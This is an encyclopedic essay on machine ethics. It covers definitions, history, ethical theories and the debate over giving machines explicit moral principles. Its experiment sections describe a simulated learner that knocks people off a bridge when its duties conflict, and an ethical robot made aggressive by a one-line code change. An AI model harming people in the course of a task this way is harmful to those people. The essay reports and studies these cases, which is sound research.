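# Machine ethics and the objection to formalising morality

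## What machine ethics is and how it differs from applied ethics

Machine ethics is research on making machines decide and act in ethically acceptable ways. Computer scientists and philosophers turn moral principles, or people's judgements about particular cases, into procedures that a computer can carry out. Many of them also aim to learn about ethics itself by stating it precisely enough for a machine to follow. Both aims have drawn objections. Some philosophers hold that nobody could write morality down as a set of rules, or that a correct procedure would still leave out the person who has to decide. Some people find the idea of calculating right and wrong repellent.

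Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, gave machine ethics its working definition in a 2004 paper with Chris Armen, describing the field as "concerned with the consequences of machine behavior toward human users and other machines". *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of systems that researchers have built or specified, still quotes this definition. The Andersons later described a more ambitious ultimate goal, which was to create a machine that guides its own choices by an ideal ethical principle or set of principles.

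The field goes by several names. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched the literature for "machine ethics", "machine morality", "artificial morality", "computational ethics" and "robot ethics". *Computational ethics* (2022), by Awad, Levine and colleagues, uses one of these names as its title. A few writers use "artificial morality" for the engineering and "machine ethics" for the philosophical questions about it, but most treat the two as synonyms. "Robot ethics" is the least reliable name for the field because it often covers how people should build, use and treat robots.

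### History

The phrase "machine ethics" is older than the field, and the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop used it in *AI Magazine* in 1987. He argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to, and suggested that people might need a theory and practice of machine ethics in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey people unless that would break the first law, and must protect themselves unless that would break either of the other two. In 1991 the computer scientist James Gips presented a paper on how one might build an ethical robot. He considered the main families of ethical theory as candidate designs and hoped that the attempt would teach people something about the theories.

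Organised research began at meetings of AAAI, the main American society for artificial intelligence. The Andersons and Armen presented their 2004 paper, *Towards Machine Ethics*, at one of its workshops. In the autumn of 2005, an AAAI symposium brought together, for the first time, researchers who wanted to put an ethical component into autonomous systems. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published the first book on the subject, *Moral Machines*, in 2009. In 2011, Cambridge University Press published *Machine Ethics*, a collection edited by the Andersons that grew out of the 2005 symposium.

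### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose a care home gives a robot the job of bringing an elderly resident her tablets, and one evening she refuses them.

Applied ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about particular practices, such as medicine or war. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the study of how people should act in specific domains of life. If a care-home resident refuses the medicine a robot reminds her to take, an applied ethicist would ask what her carers should do, considering whether she understands the risk, how much harm a missed dose does and how far a nurse may go in persuading her. A computer ethicist would ask how people should use the robot, including whether the home should have put it in her room, who may read its record of her refusals and who answers for a mistake. A researcher in machine ethics would ask what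 procedure the robot should use to turn what it can detect into an action, such as reminding her again, waiting, accepting the refusal or calling a nurse. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020), distinguishes the last two fields by treating machines as objects in computer ethics, meaning tools that people make and use, and as subjects in machine ethics.

Machine ethics overlaps with applied ethics. Zhong and colleagues place applied ethics outside the scope of their survey, but many of the systems they describe use rules from particular practices, including the principles of biomedical ethics, the laws of war and the British Highway Code. Machine ethicists routinely borrow such rules, and differ from applied ethicists mainly in the point at which they can consider their work finished.

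An applied ethicist can conclude that carers should respect a competent refusal unless the danger is serious, and leave the nurse to recognise competence and serious danger. Before a robot can act on that conclusion, somebody has to settle what counts as a refusal (whether a shaken head or an hour's silence does, for example), how grave and how probable a danger has to be, how long to wait before asking again, and what to do if the robot calls a nurse and no nurse comes. People rarely state their moral knowledge in that much detail. As Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, a programmer therefore has to interpret it first, and may lose or distort some of it.

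Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, put the same point in philosophers' terms. They argue that the core difficulty lies less in finding a criterion of rightness (an account of what makes an act right) than in developing an adequate decision procedure. They divide the procedure into stages. During evaluation, the machine identifies the morally relevant features of each option and rates the options accordingly. During assessment, it sorts the options into categories such as permissible, impermissible and obligatory. In the decision stage, it selects an option and carries it out. For this stage, the designers must also have specified how to proceed when no option is permissible.

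Their example is a program that must decide whether to censor a social media post containing the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child in wartime. Suppose the program gives censoring the post 3 points and leaving it up 4. If the designers rule that any option with a positive score is permissible, the program may do either, but will leave the post up because that scores higher. If they rule that preserving the historical record comes first, leaving it up is the only permissible option. A human moderator could reach the same result without choosing between these rules, but the designers have to choose because the rules may give different answers for another photograph.

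### Moor's four kinds of agent

Machines can be ethical in weaker and stronger senses. The philosopher James Moor classified these senses in 2006, and later writers in the field have widely used his scheme. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) restates it with examples.

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A computerised watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to behave acceptably, usually for safety or security, without representing ethical principles or knowledge. Moor's example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount. Zhong and colleagues observe that its programmers have made it accurate but have given it no notion of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles or knowledge and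 uses them to decide what to do in a variety of situations. Moor cites Asimov's fictional robots, which consult the three laws before they act. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements, can often justify them, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor proposed the explicit ethical agent as the proper object of research, and in 2007 he still called such a robot futuristic. In 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 systems, including only those that were explicitly sensitive to ethical variables in Moor's sense. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Moor had in mind a machine that could make sensitive judgements and resolve conflicts between principles as the facts required, while many of the 48 were prototypes, and over half of their designers had evaluated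 them informally or not at all. Moor also allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

Many writers use the term "artificial moral agent" for a machine that makes moral decisions and acts on them, but they disagree about whether it must also be responsible for what it does. Kenneth Himma holds that any moral agent must be conscious and able to deliberate and choose freely, which rules out the machines he knew of. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility. In their view, an agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome and the outcome can be morally assessed, but it is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. Tolmeijer and colleagues, who discuss both views, found the dispute so complicated that they dropped the term and wrote of "ethical machines"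 instead.

### Theories and methods

Most designers of explicit agents start from one of the major families of ethical theory. Tolmeijer and colleagues introduce these families with the example of a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man when a group of teenagers harasses him.

Consequentialists judge an action by its results. In the usual version, the right action is the one that brings about the most well-being overall. They would approve of what the woman did because the pain and humiliation she spared the man outweighed the teenagers' amusement.

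Deontologists judge an action by whether it follows the moral rules or duties that apply to it. They would approve of helping people in distress because there is a duty to do so.

Virtue ethicists look first at character and call an action good if the agent shows a virtue in performing it. They would approve of the woman's action because she showed benevolence and courage.

All of them approve, but the choice of theory determines what a programmer must give the machine. A consequentialist program requires forecasts of what each action will lead to and a scale for comparing the results. A duty-based program requires a list of duties and a way to proceed when they conflict. The requirements of a virtue program are much less clear, because nobody is sure what it would mean for a machine to have a character. Consistent with this, Tolmeijer and colleagues classed fifteen systems in the survey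 as purely duty-based, nine as purely consequentialist and none as purely virtue-based. Twelve more mixed theories, and two followed particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles because what counts as a reason varies with the case. Zhong and colleagues report a rise since then in attempts to build artificial virtuous agents, though the researchers interpret virtue ethics in quite different ways.

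Designers also choose where the machine's ethics comes from. The standard terms come from Allen, Iva Smit and Wallach (2005). In a top-down method, designers translate a theory or a set of principles into instructions. In a bottom-up method, the machine learns from cases. The designers of the care robot, for example, might collect several thousand refusals, each with a verdict from experienced nurses, and train a program to predict the verdict. Hybrid methods combine the two. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a common one, in which the machine learns some of the information a theory requires, such as how good or bad various outcomes are, and then applies the theory.

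Top-down rules cannot cover every situation, and a rule that states all its exceptions becomes extremely long. A bottom-up system may learn the wrong lesson from its examples or fail on cases unlike them. It is also harder to verify, because the established techniques for proving that a program meets its specification need explicit rules. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 version of his argument for general readers, Moor guessed that conventional programming was perhaps the best way to give a robot ethical knowledge, and mentioned training a neural network as the alternative.

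Most of the field agreed with him for some time. In the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, most systems were top-down and a little under 25 per cent were hybrid. Logical reasoning was the most common technique, and only about 10 per cent of authors relied on machine learning alone. These shares probably understate the learning work of the period, because the survey concentrated on theories programmed into machines and left out some studies that drew ethics from human data. The shares are also out of date. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) wrote a new review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, because earlier ones had tended to omit reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and because such studies had become numerous only in the last few years. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik also report a "visible increase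 in machine learning contributions" since the surveys of around 2020, including work on large language models.

The amount of material has also grown. Zhong and colleagues describe a system from the 1990s whose designers worked from about 400 cases analysed by a board of professional engineers. The 2018 Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, gathered over 40 million decisions.

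### Grades of formalisation

Formalising a moral claim or theory means stating it in a notation so exact that its consequences follow by fixed rules. But people use the word loosely, for efforts that differ a good deal in strictness.

Exact wording is the mildest of these. "The right action is the one that produces the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally" is exact by the standards of moral philosophy, but a reader still has to work out what follows from it.

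Logic or mathematics takes that job away from the reader. In deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, a fixed rule leads from "it is obligatory to tell the nurse" to "it is permitted to tell the nurse", whatever anyone thinks about nurses. The sentence about pleasure also has a mathematical form, which the Andersons and Armen used in an early program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham:

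total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of (intensity × duration × probability)

Intensity runs from −2 to 2, and duration might be in days. Suppose that calling a nurse has an even chance of mildly annoying the resident for two days (−1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1) and an even chance of reassuring her daughter for three days (1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5), for a total of 0.5. If the robot accepts the refusal, the resident will very probably be content for a day (1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8), but there is a small chance that her daughter will worry for three days (−1 × 3 × 0.2 = −0.6), for a total of 0.2. Calling the nurse therefore scores higher. If the resident's annoyance lasts three days instead of two, the total for calling the nurse falls to 0, and accepting the refusal scores higher. The formula determines the result once the numbers are chosen, but it doesn't help to choose them or to decide whether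 pleasure is the right thing to count.

A running program has to meet even stricter requirements, because it must get the numbers from somewhere and finish in time to be useful. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between the problem a theory poses, the method of solving it and the machine that runs the method. For example, finding the action with the best consequences is a problem. One program might solve it by examining every possible sequence of actions, and another by using a short cut that is usually right. If the short cut failed, that would not be evidence against the theory. Even a perfectly clear theory could pose a problem that no computer could solve in the time available.

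A program can run without containing a formalised moral theory. A neural network trained to predict nurses' verdicts does exact arithmetic, but nobody may be able to state the principle it follows, if it follows one. An objection to writing morality down as principles therefore does not automatically apply to such a network.

### AI alignment, and a doubt about the subject

The growth of learning methods has brought machine ethics close to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and in line with human values. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish the two by where their standards come from. Machine ethics researchers mostly draw on moral philosophy and try to give machines the capacity to make ethical decisions. Because people do not agree on any moral theory, alignment researchers tend to look for values on which people's views overlap, or for a fair way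 to combine those views. Their best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's alternative answers and developers use the comparisons as rewards in further training.

Baum and Slavkovik think machine ethics and alignment differ mainly in method. Machine ethicists build explicit moral reasoning into a machine, while alignment researchers aim for acceptable behaviour less directly, typically without representing morality explicitly. In the care home, a machine ethicist would have to specify how much weight a refusal carries against a risk to health. An alignment researcher could ask a few hundred people which of two responses by the robot they preferred, and train it on the answers. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this still requires moral choices about whose preferences count (the nurses' or the residents', for example), how to elicit them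 and how to combine them when they conflict, and that these choices may end up hidden inside the trained model. They add that the boundary between the fields is not always sharp. It probably cannot be, since a bottom-up machine ethicist who trains a system on human verdicts is doing something very like alignment.

Müller has a more basic doubt about whether there is a consistent notion of machine ethics. Some of the discussion, he notes, assumes that machines can be agents responsible for their actions. On this strong reading, the field may have no subject, since no such machines existed when he wrote. On a weak reading, the subject exists, but "having an ethics" then means something that nobody would normally accept as sufficient, such as an ethics without reflection. He also suspects that some of the enthusiasm comes from wrongly inferring that machines need an ethics of their own because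 they act in ethically relevant ways. Cars and medicines also have ethically relevant effects, but they don't need an ethics of their own.

The doubt is a reason not to describe existing programs as moral agents in the full sense. It is a weaker objection to a field that studies procedures for making ethically acceptable decisions, because one can ask whether a robot handles a refused tablet well without supposing that it has reflected on the matter. Moor had defended much the same middle position. He thought that aiming for full ethical agents was too ambitious, at least for the time being, and that settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little".

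## The practical case for giving machines explicit principles

People don't expect a cash machine to have a moral theory, so anyone who wants a machine to reason from explicit ethical principles has to explain why it needs them. The Andersons gave an influential explanation in 2007. Critics have replied that designers should make machines safe and leave ethics to people.

### The Andersons' argument

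The argument begins with machines that can already hurt people. By 2007 a car had driven itself across 132 miles of desert, the US Army was developing armed robotic vehicles, and South Korea had enlisted more than 30 companies to put a robot in every home. The Andersons concluded that such machines could cause harm unless somebody built in a safeguard, and added that the public might not tolerate autonomous machines without one.

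Up to this point, a well-designed implicit ethical agent would be enough. The Andersons went further because they thought a machine should be able to justify its choices. People affected by a decision will ask for the reason, and a machine can cite a principle only if it represents one, not if designers have merely trained it to give right answers or written the answers in one by one. The Andersons likened this difference to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it.

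They also argued that designers cannot foresee every situation. Suppose the care-home robot's only instruction about refused tablets is to remind the resident after ten minutes and then call a nurse. One night she refuses because the last dose made her sick. The instruction doesn't cover that case, but a principle that weighs the harm of a missed dose against her right to refuse does, provided the robot can find out about the sickness.

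Finally, the Andersons thought machines might behave better than people. People favour themselves and those close to them, a tendency the philosopher Eric Dietrich traces to evolution. Engineers could build a machine without it. People who try to maximise good consequences also tend to estimate when they should calculate, and they overlook some of their options. A program could calculate exactly and consider more of the possible actions.

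The point about justification is the strongest of these, but it holds only if the explanation reflects the process that actually produced the decision. Otherwise, as Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, the explanation is only a "just-so" story. The point about unforeseen cases is weaker, because the answer a principle guarantees in a new situation may be a bad one. Cave and colleagues note that people reason about morality all the time and still act badly. Impartiality also depends on what the designers put in. A program can count everyone's pleasure equally and still use estimates that are wrong more often for some people than for others.

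### The reasons under attack

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins rejected seven reasons that researchers had given for building artificial moral agents and asked machine ethicists for better ones. They used the term for robots that reason morally about more than safety, without a person's input at the time. Formosa and Ryan responded in *Making Moral Machines* with a qualified defence of building such agents. Poulsen, Byford and six colleagues, including the Andersons, replied separately in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) and often disagreed with each other.

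One of the seven reasons is that moral machines are inevitable, because the market will put robots into hospitals, homes and wars. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that almost any machine can hurt someone, so if working in a morally charged setting were enough to require moral reasoning, even toasters would need it. They say the need depends on whether people give the machine a moral role, which people don't have to do. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is at risk of a heart attack, while a human operator decides what to do.

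Formosa and Ryan accept the point about toasters but deny that it applies to every machine. Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, distinguishes machines that support a person from machines that replace one. Corti only supports a person who does the job, but a health service that automated the whole job would also hand over the parts that require moral judgement from a human operator. Alan Winfield, a roboticist and another co-author, agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. In 2019 he could point out that the only ones in existence were a handful of laboratory prototypes. Inevitability would be a poor reason to build them anyway, since bad things can be inevitable. That leaves Fossa's conditional claim, which applies only to tasks that people choose to automate completely.

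A better argument is that as robots become more complex and harder to predict, they need moral competence to govern what they do in situations nobody planned for. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict the situations in which they operate. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, but this doesn't matter because a move in Go hurts no one. Robbins later extended the idea to physical machines under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher doesn't need to detect where people are standing because it works inside a box, and self-driving cars could similarly have zones closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers.

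Formosa and Ryan reply that such zones would leave people everywhere else exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a car could still break down in front of another one inside the zone. Winfield, again disagreeing with his allies, thinks that all robots are somewhat unpredictable because the world is, so complexity is no special reason to build moral ones. The argument seems to hold for machines that would lose most of their benefit if confined, such as cars and care robots, and for few others.

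Public trust is a weaker argument for moral machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish trusting a person, who can betray us, from relying on a machine, and they find it inconsistent to call a machine both unpredictable and trustworthy. Formosa and Ryan think people can trust machines in both senses but concede that moral reasoning might reduce trust. For example, a bomb that may fail to explode when it detects a child is less predictable than an ordinary bomb. Winfield points out that nobody has run the field trials that would settle the matter. He thinks an elderly person would trust a care robot because it behaves as she expects and can explain its actions in plain language. This supports building machines that explain themselves, which the Andersons already wanted, but adds no separate reason to build moral machines.

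Some writers hope that moral machines would refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone knows which uses to block. A car that will not start for a drunk driver may trap a drunk woman fleeing a violent partner, and it is unclear whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. Erica Neely, replying with Poulsen and colleagues, agrees that preventing misuse is a bad general reason for building moral machines, since people can misuse almost anything. She thinks whether the robot should bring the wine depends on its job. It should bring the glass if it merely extends its owner's reach, but should probably refuse if he has asked it to look after his health, unless he is dying and comfort matters more. The example does little to support the argument about misuse, but it shows why a care robot, unlike a mechanical grabber, might need to weigh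 several considerations.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to the claim that machines would be morally better than people. They argue that the claim presupposes moral realism (roughly, the view that moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes), that emotions contribute to good judgement, and that people who delegate moral decisions will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer with the example of a driver who has a split second to choose between hitting a child and hitting a tree. The driver can only react by instinct, while a self-driving car may have time to apply a rule that somebody has thought about. One can prefer the considered rule without being a moral realist. Formosa and Ryan also suggest that machines might decide well without emotions, but they take the loss of skill seriously. Their reply therefore shows that machines have an advantage in emergencies, but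 not that they are morally better in general.

Two reasons remain. The first, the claim that the work improves our understanding of morality, is about knowledge rather than practice. The second, preventing harm, leads to the critics' main alternative.

### Whether safety is enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that the way to stop machines hurting people is to make them safe. An automatic lift door can crush someone, so engineers fit a sensor instead of trying to make the door reason about whether crushing people is wrong.

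Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which safety is not enough to guide a machine's actions. A robot that is safe because it never pushes anyone into a river may also never pull anyone out. When a robot has to share scarce medicine among several patients, or a car must hit one person or another, it cannot keep everyone safe. Safety can also conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses her tablets. Fossa imagines a gravely weakened patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, and a robot that keeps feeding her without injuring her. The robot meets its safety specification, but many people would still think it was doing wrong.

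The river example has a formal counterpart in computer science. A requirement is a safety property if any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. "Never push anyone into the water" is one. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, because the good thing might still happen later. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis in computer science, gives the case of a person who is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. A robot that leaves him there for a week has not yet broken the requirement to get him out eventually, so safety constraints alone cannot enforce that duty.

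Even the lift door suggests that a designer can't specify "safe" without making moral choices. Somebody has to decide how much force is acceptable, and whether to make lifts slower for everyone to spare a few people a bruise. Adam Poulsen's own proposal is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls but takes them back if she is about to hit something. He puts safety before independence, a moral ranking that some users might dispute. The Andersons give a case in which the opposite ranking seems right, at least for minor harms: a robot minding a child should knock him over if that stops him running in front of a car.

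But it doesn't follow that the machine has to do the moral reasoning. The makers of the lift settled the matter in advance, and the door only has to detect an obstacle. Cave and colleagues imagine an automated factory that must shut down whenever a person walks in. Detecting the person may be very difficult, but the moral part is a single rule that the designers can write beforehand. They think moral reasoning in the machine becomes useful when people cannot state a fully specific rule and the situations are too varied to list.

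The self-driving car, which Formosa and Ryan use most, is not their best example by this test. A legislature could decide in advance how cars should behave in unavoidable crashes, and Alejandro Rosas, who also replied with Poulsen, thinks that cars should just be built to comply with the law. Formosa and Ryan would count a car that swerves towards the smaller number of pedestrians as an explicit ethical agent if it does so on utilitarian grounds, but Cave and colleagues would presumably say that applying one unambiguous rule involves hardly any ethical reasoning. The care robot is a stronger example, because the right response to a refusal depends on the danger, the patient's understanding and her reasons, and nobody can list all the combinations. Even there, people could keep the decision for themselves by having the robot call a nurse every time. The case for explicit principles is therefore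 strongest where the situations are open-ended and no person can take over in time.

### A robot that simulates consequences

Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol built one of the few physical robots with an ethical rule. The small wheeled robot had to cross an arena that contained a second robot, which stood in for a human, and a marked area of floor, which represented a hole. The first robot carried a simulation, which Winfield calls a consequence engine, of itself, the other robot and the hole. Before each move, the engine predicted what would happen to both robots after each action the first robot could take.

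The robot then chose its action by a short set of rules. If the stand-in would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot carried on with its task. If not, it took the action least harmful to the stand-in, even when that meant leaving its route and risking a collision, because a collision is less harmful than a fall.

When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot moved across and intercepted it. The team then sent two towards the hole at once. The robot saved one in some trials and both in a few, but in 14 of 33 it saved neither. It kept repeating its simulations, and a new result could send it back towards the stand-in it had just left, so that it reached neither in time.

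Formosa and Ryan report Keith Miller and colleagues' criticism that making the robot more capable would solve this problem and making it more ethical would not. Formosa and Ryan reply that no robot, however capable, can save everyone in every situation, so some will have to choose. Both points are fair, but neither quite describes the 14 failures. Saving either stand-in would have been better than saving neither, so the robot needed a rule for near-ties and a rule for sticking to a choice, not a theory of whose life matters more. In Baum and Slavkovik's terms, the robot had an adequate criterion of rightness, least harm, but an inadequate decision procedure.

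Winfield discussed the robot's moral standing in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), a post on the robotics news site Robohub. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had told him that the robot responds to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions, which matter in almost any plausible theory. He considers it an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense because it models consequences and chooses among them by ethical rules. But he also calls it an "ethical zombie", since the rules compel its choices and it cannot justify them afterwards. The Andersons wanted explicit agents largely because they could justify what they did, but Winfield's robot suggests that this ability has to be built in addition to the ethical rules.

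### A reasoning unit for a reinforcement learner

Dargasz's system comes closer to what the Andersons had in mind. It adds a reasoning unit to an ordinary reinforcement learner, and this unit controls what the learner may do. Dargasz based the system on a proposal by Kevin Baum and colleagues and on the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons.

The learner lives in a simulated grid with two shores and a narrow bridge, and earns a reward for delivering a package to the far shore. People cross the bridge, and the learner may knock them off if it collides with them. Others fall into the water and drown unless it pulls them out. The reasoning unit has two rules:

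- if someone is on the bridge, do not push anyone off;
- if someone is in the water, rescue them.

At each step the unit receives the morally relevant facts, finds the rules that apply, and checks whether the learner can satisfy them together. Two obligations conflict if no next move would comply with both. The unit then follows the higher-ranked rule, or picks one at random if nobody has ranked them.

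The unit's response depends on the kind of obligation. It enforces a constraint, such as "Do not push", with a shield, a filter that removes the forbidden moves. If the learner stands directly above a person on the bridge, the shield removes "down", and the learner chooses whichever remaining move best serves the delivery. For a goal, such as "Rescue", the unit transfers control from the delivery program to a separate network trained only to rescue people, and the learner must make the move this network selects.

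The ranking comes from corrections by a "moral judge" that watches the learner. When the judge disapproves of a move, it names the obligation the learner should have met and the fact that gave rise to it. The unit adds the corresponding rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it had just followed.

Dargasz had the judge teach the learner to put rescue first. In 1,000 test runs, the learner delivered the package every time and carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which someone fell in. It pushed people off the bridge only in the 44 runs in which the two duties conflicted. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second learner with no reasoning unit, using a single reward that combined the delivery with moral gains and losses. The second learner did better on these measures, carrying out a rescue in all 874 runs that called for one and pushing nobody. It had learned that it could wait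 a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time.

Dargasz regards this as a flaw, because the second learner had picked up the fixed drowning time of one simulation, which a robot at a real river would not know. The worry is reasonable, but the reasoning unit has the opposite weakness, because its ranking ignores the odds. Dargasz also ran a version in which every run started in the conflict and the person in the water had a set chance of drowning at each step. When that chance was 10 per cent, the first learner saved the person in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed someone off the bridge in 456. At 30 per cent, it saved the person in only 413 runs and still pushed someone in 450. It went on endangering one person to try to save another whom it would more often than not fail to save. Dargasz acknowledges this limitation and compares it with the charge of fanaticism against strict duty-based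 ethics.

The shield also had a side effect. In a version with two bridges, one permanently blocked by a bystander, a learner trained without the shield had settled on the blocked bridge as its route. Once Dargasz switched the shield on, the learner repeatedly tried to step onto that bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs. A learner trained with the shield took the other bridge and delivered every time. This suggests that moral limits may not work well when they are added after a machine has been trained.

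The design's great advantage is that anyone can inspect and correct the ranking, which is hard to do with a combined reward. The experiments show that the unit can learn and follow a ranking. They leave open whether a group of people could supply a good one, because the judge was a program applying rules that Dargasz had chosen.

### The risks

Cave and colleagues think there are good initial reasons to pursue machine ethics, but only if people can manage four kinds of risk. The most immediate is that a machine's moral reasoning fails or someone corrupts it. A small mistake that affects few people when one driver makes it adds up when every car from a large manufacturer makes it. Machines also fail in ways people do not expect. Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than a line of code. Winfield concludes that such robots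 are unusually vulnerable because their ethical behaviour depends on a few lines.

Another risk is that one group's values spread everywhere. Philosophers disagree about whether morality ranks all possible actions from best to worst. Value pluralists believe it leaves some unranked, because the values at stake have no common measure. A machine still has to act in these cases, and every copy will use whatever tie-breaker its programmers chose. When two nurses settle a hard case differently, the variety does no obvious harm and may even be worth having, but a thousand identical robots would all settle it the same way.

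Cave and colleagues also worry that engineers might create moral patients, beings whose own interests count. People might owe these machines consideration and be unable to switch them off at will. Formosa and Ryan reply that this worry applies to conscious machines, and neither of the systems above gives much reason to suspect consciousness.

The last risk is to people's own moral judgement, and it applies even to machines that work well. Cave and colleagues draw on the writer Tim Harford, who argues that automatic systems hide the incompetence of their users, erode the skills of competent ones, and tend to fail in the most difficult situations. His example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall. Formosa and Ryan answer that people will keep plenty of occasions for moral judgement, and that the danger depends on how much they delegate. In a care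 home, the danger could arise quite quickly. If the robot dealt with all the ordinary refusals and called the nurses only for the hardest ones, they would have little practice to draw on.

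## The case that formalising ethics is a way to learn about it

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also rejected the claim that trying to build moral machines improves people's understanding of morality. The risks of putting such machines to work don't count against this claim, because researchers might learn something about ethics from a program that never leaves the laboratory. The usual objection to it is that formal accounts of ethics are reductive, meaning that they leave out something essential to morality but are taken to be complete.

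Defenders can answer without claiming that a formal model captures all of morality. They can use the model to find out what a moral view commits its holders to. Someone who writes utilitarianism as a sum need not believe that morality is a sum. She need only hold that anyone who accepts utilitarianism must either accept what follows from the sum or show where the translation went wrong. If what follows is repellent, she has learned that either the view or her statement of it is at fault.

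Wallach, Allen and Smit took roughly this position in 2008. Luthra (2018), in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, quotes their remark that a claim to reduce ethics to science "would at best be naive". They still expected to learn a great deal from the engineering, because it would force people to break moral decisions into parts and discover which decisions they could codify as principles that a machine can apply mechanically, and which they could not. Even a critic who thinks morality is hard to codify has some reason to welcome the attempt, since its failures would show where the difficulty lies.

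### Knuth, Dennett and the Andersons

Gips (1991) made the argument in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, before the field had a settled name. He thought that a consequentialist robot would need only one thing from ethics, the method of evaluating results. He found that philosophers had written many books about particular ethical systems, but that the systems often still lacked the detail a programmer needs.

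Gips saw this as an opportunity, and quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written in 1973 that "a person doesn't really understand something until he can teach it to a computer". Gips hoped that people who tried to program ethical theories would uncover the assumptions built into them, and might even learn to behave better. He also wondered whether philosophers were the right people to ask, and suggested that an engineer might do better to follow Mother Teresa around, ask her why she did what she did, and program the answers.

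Knuth's maxim is too strong. A good nurse understands when a patient's refusal of tablets is a real refusal, but she could not write an algorithm for recognising one. The maxim also applies less well now than it did in 1973, when teaching something to a computer generally meant writing out the steps, so the teacher had to know them. An engineer can now train a network on the nurse's verdicts without the engineer or the nurse gaining the understanding Knuth had in mind. His point still holds for explicit procedures, because someone who tries to write one finds out which steps they can't supply.

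In 1988 the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a fuller account of why a computer should help, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*. He described most AI projects as thought experiments. A philosopher who imagines a case fills in the background with whatever seems plausible, whereas an AI researcher has to replace some of that background with details that will run on a computer within limits of time and memory. Dennett said that philosophers are hardly ever surprised by the results of their own thought experiments, while AI researchers are surprised constantly. His best example was the frame problem. A robot approaching a cliff must recall what it knows about gravity and brakes before it goes over, without first working through everything else it knows. Dennett thought that generations of philosophers had missed this problem because they cared about certainty and hardly at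 all about speed.

He was writing about the mind, however, and failures can be harder to identify in ethics. When a program for understanding stories fails, anyone can see that it has misunderstood the story. A program for choosing the right action always produces an action, and somebody has to judge whether that action is wrong. Sometimes this is easy. Everyone agreed that Winfield's robot should save at least one of the two stand-ins, so nobody needed a moral theory to recognise the 14 trials in which it saved neither as failures. Running a program can show that a procedure misses an agreed aim, or that a theory has implications its supporters had not expected. People still have to use moral judgement to decide whether the aim or the theory is right.

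In arguing for machine ethics, the Andersons quoted Dennett's remark, from a 2006 lecture, that AI "makes philosophy honest". They complained that ethical theorists too often gave little thought to application and tested their theories on artificial examples. Biomedical ethicists were the exception because they had to advise hospitals about real patients, and the Andersons believed this was one reason these ethicists had begun to agree with each other. Programmers must also deal with particular cases, so they would force other ethicists to pay the same attention to detail.

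In places the Andersons went well beyond treating formal models as instruments. They wrote that ethics must be made computable so that it is clear exactly how agents ought to behave, and they hoped to find "a clear, objective basis for ethics", partly to restrain people who behave badly. A critic could fairly call that hope reductive, but the more modest argument that formalising ethics is a way to learn about it doesn't depend on that hope.

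### Gaps, contradictions and new principles

People who formalise a theory may discover gaps, contradictions, or unstated assumptions in it. They may also find principles that nobody had thought of. Some of these discoveries require a running program, but many come earlier, while they are still trying to write the theory down.

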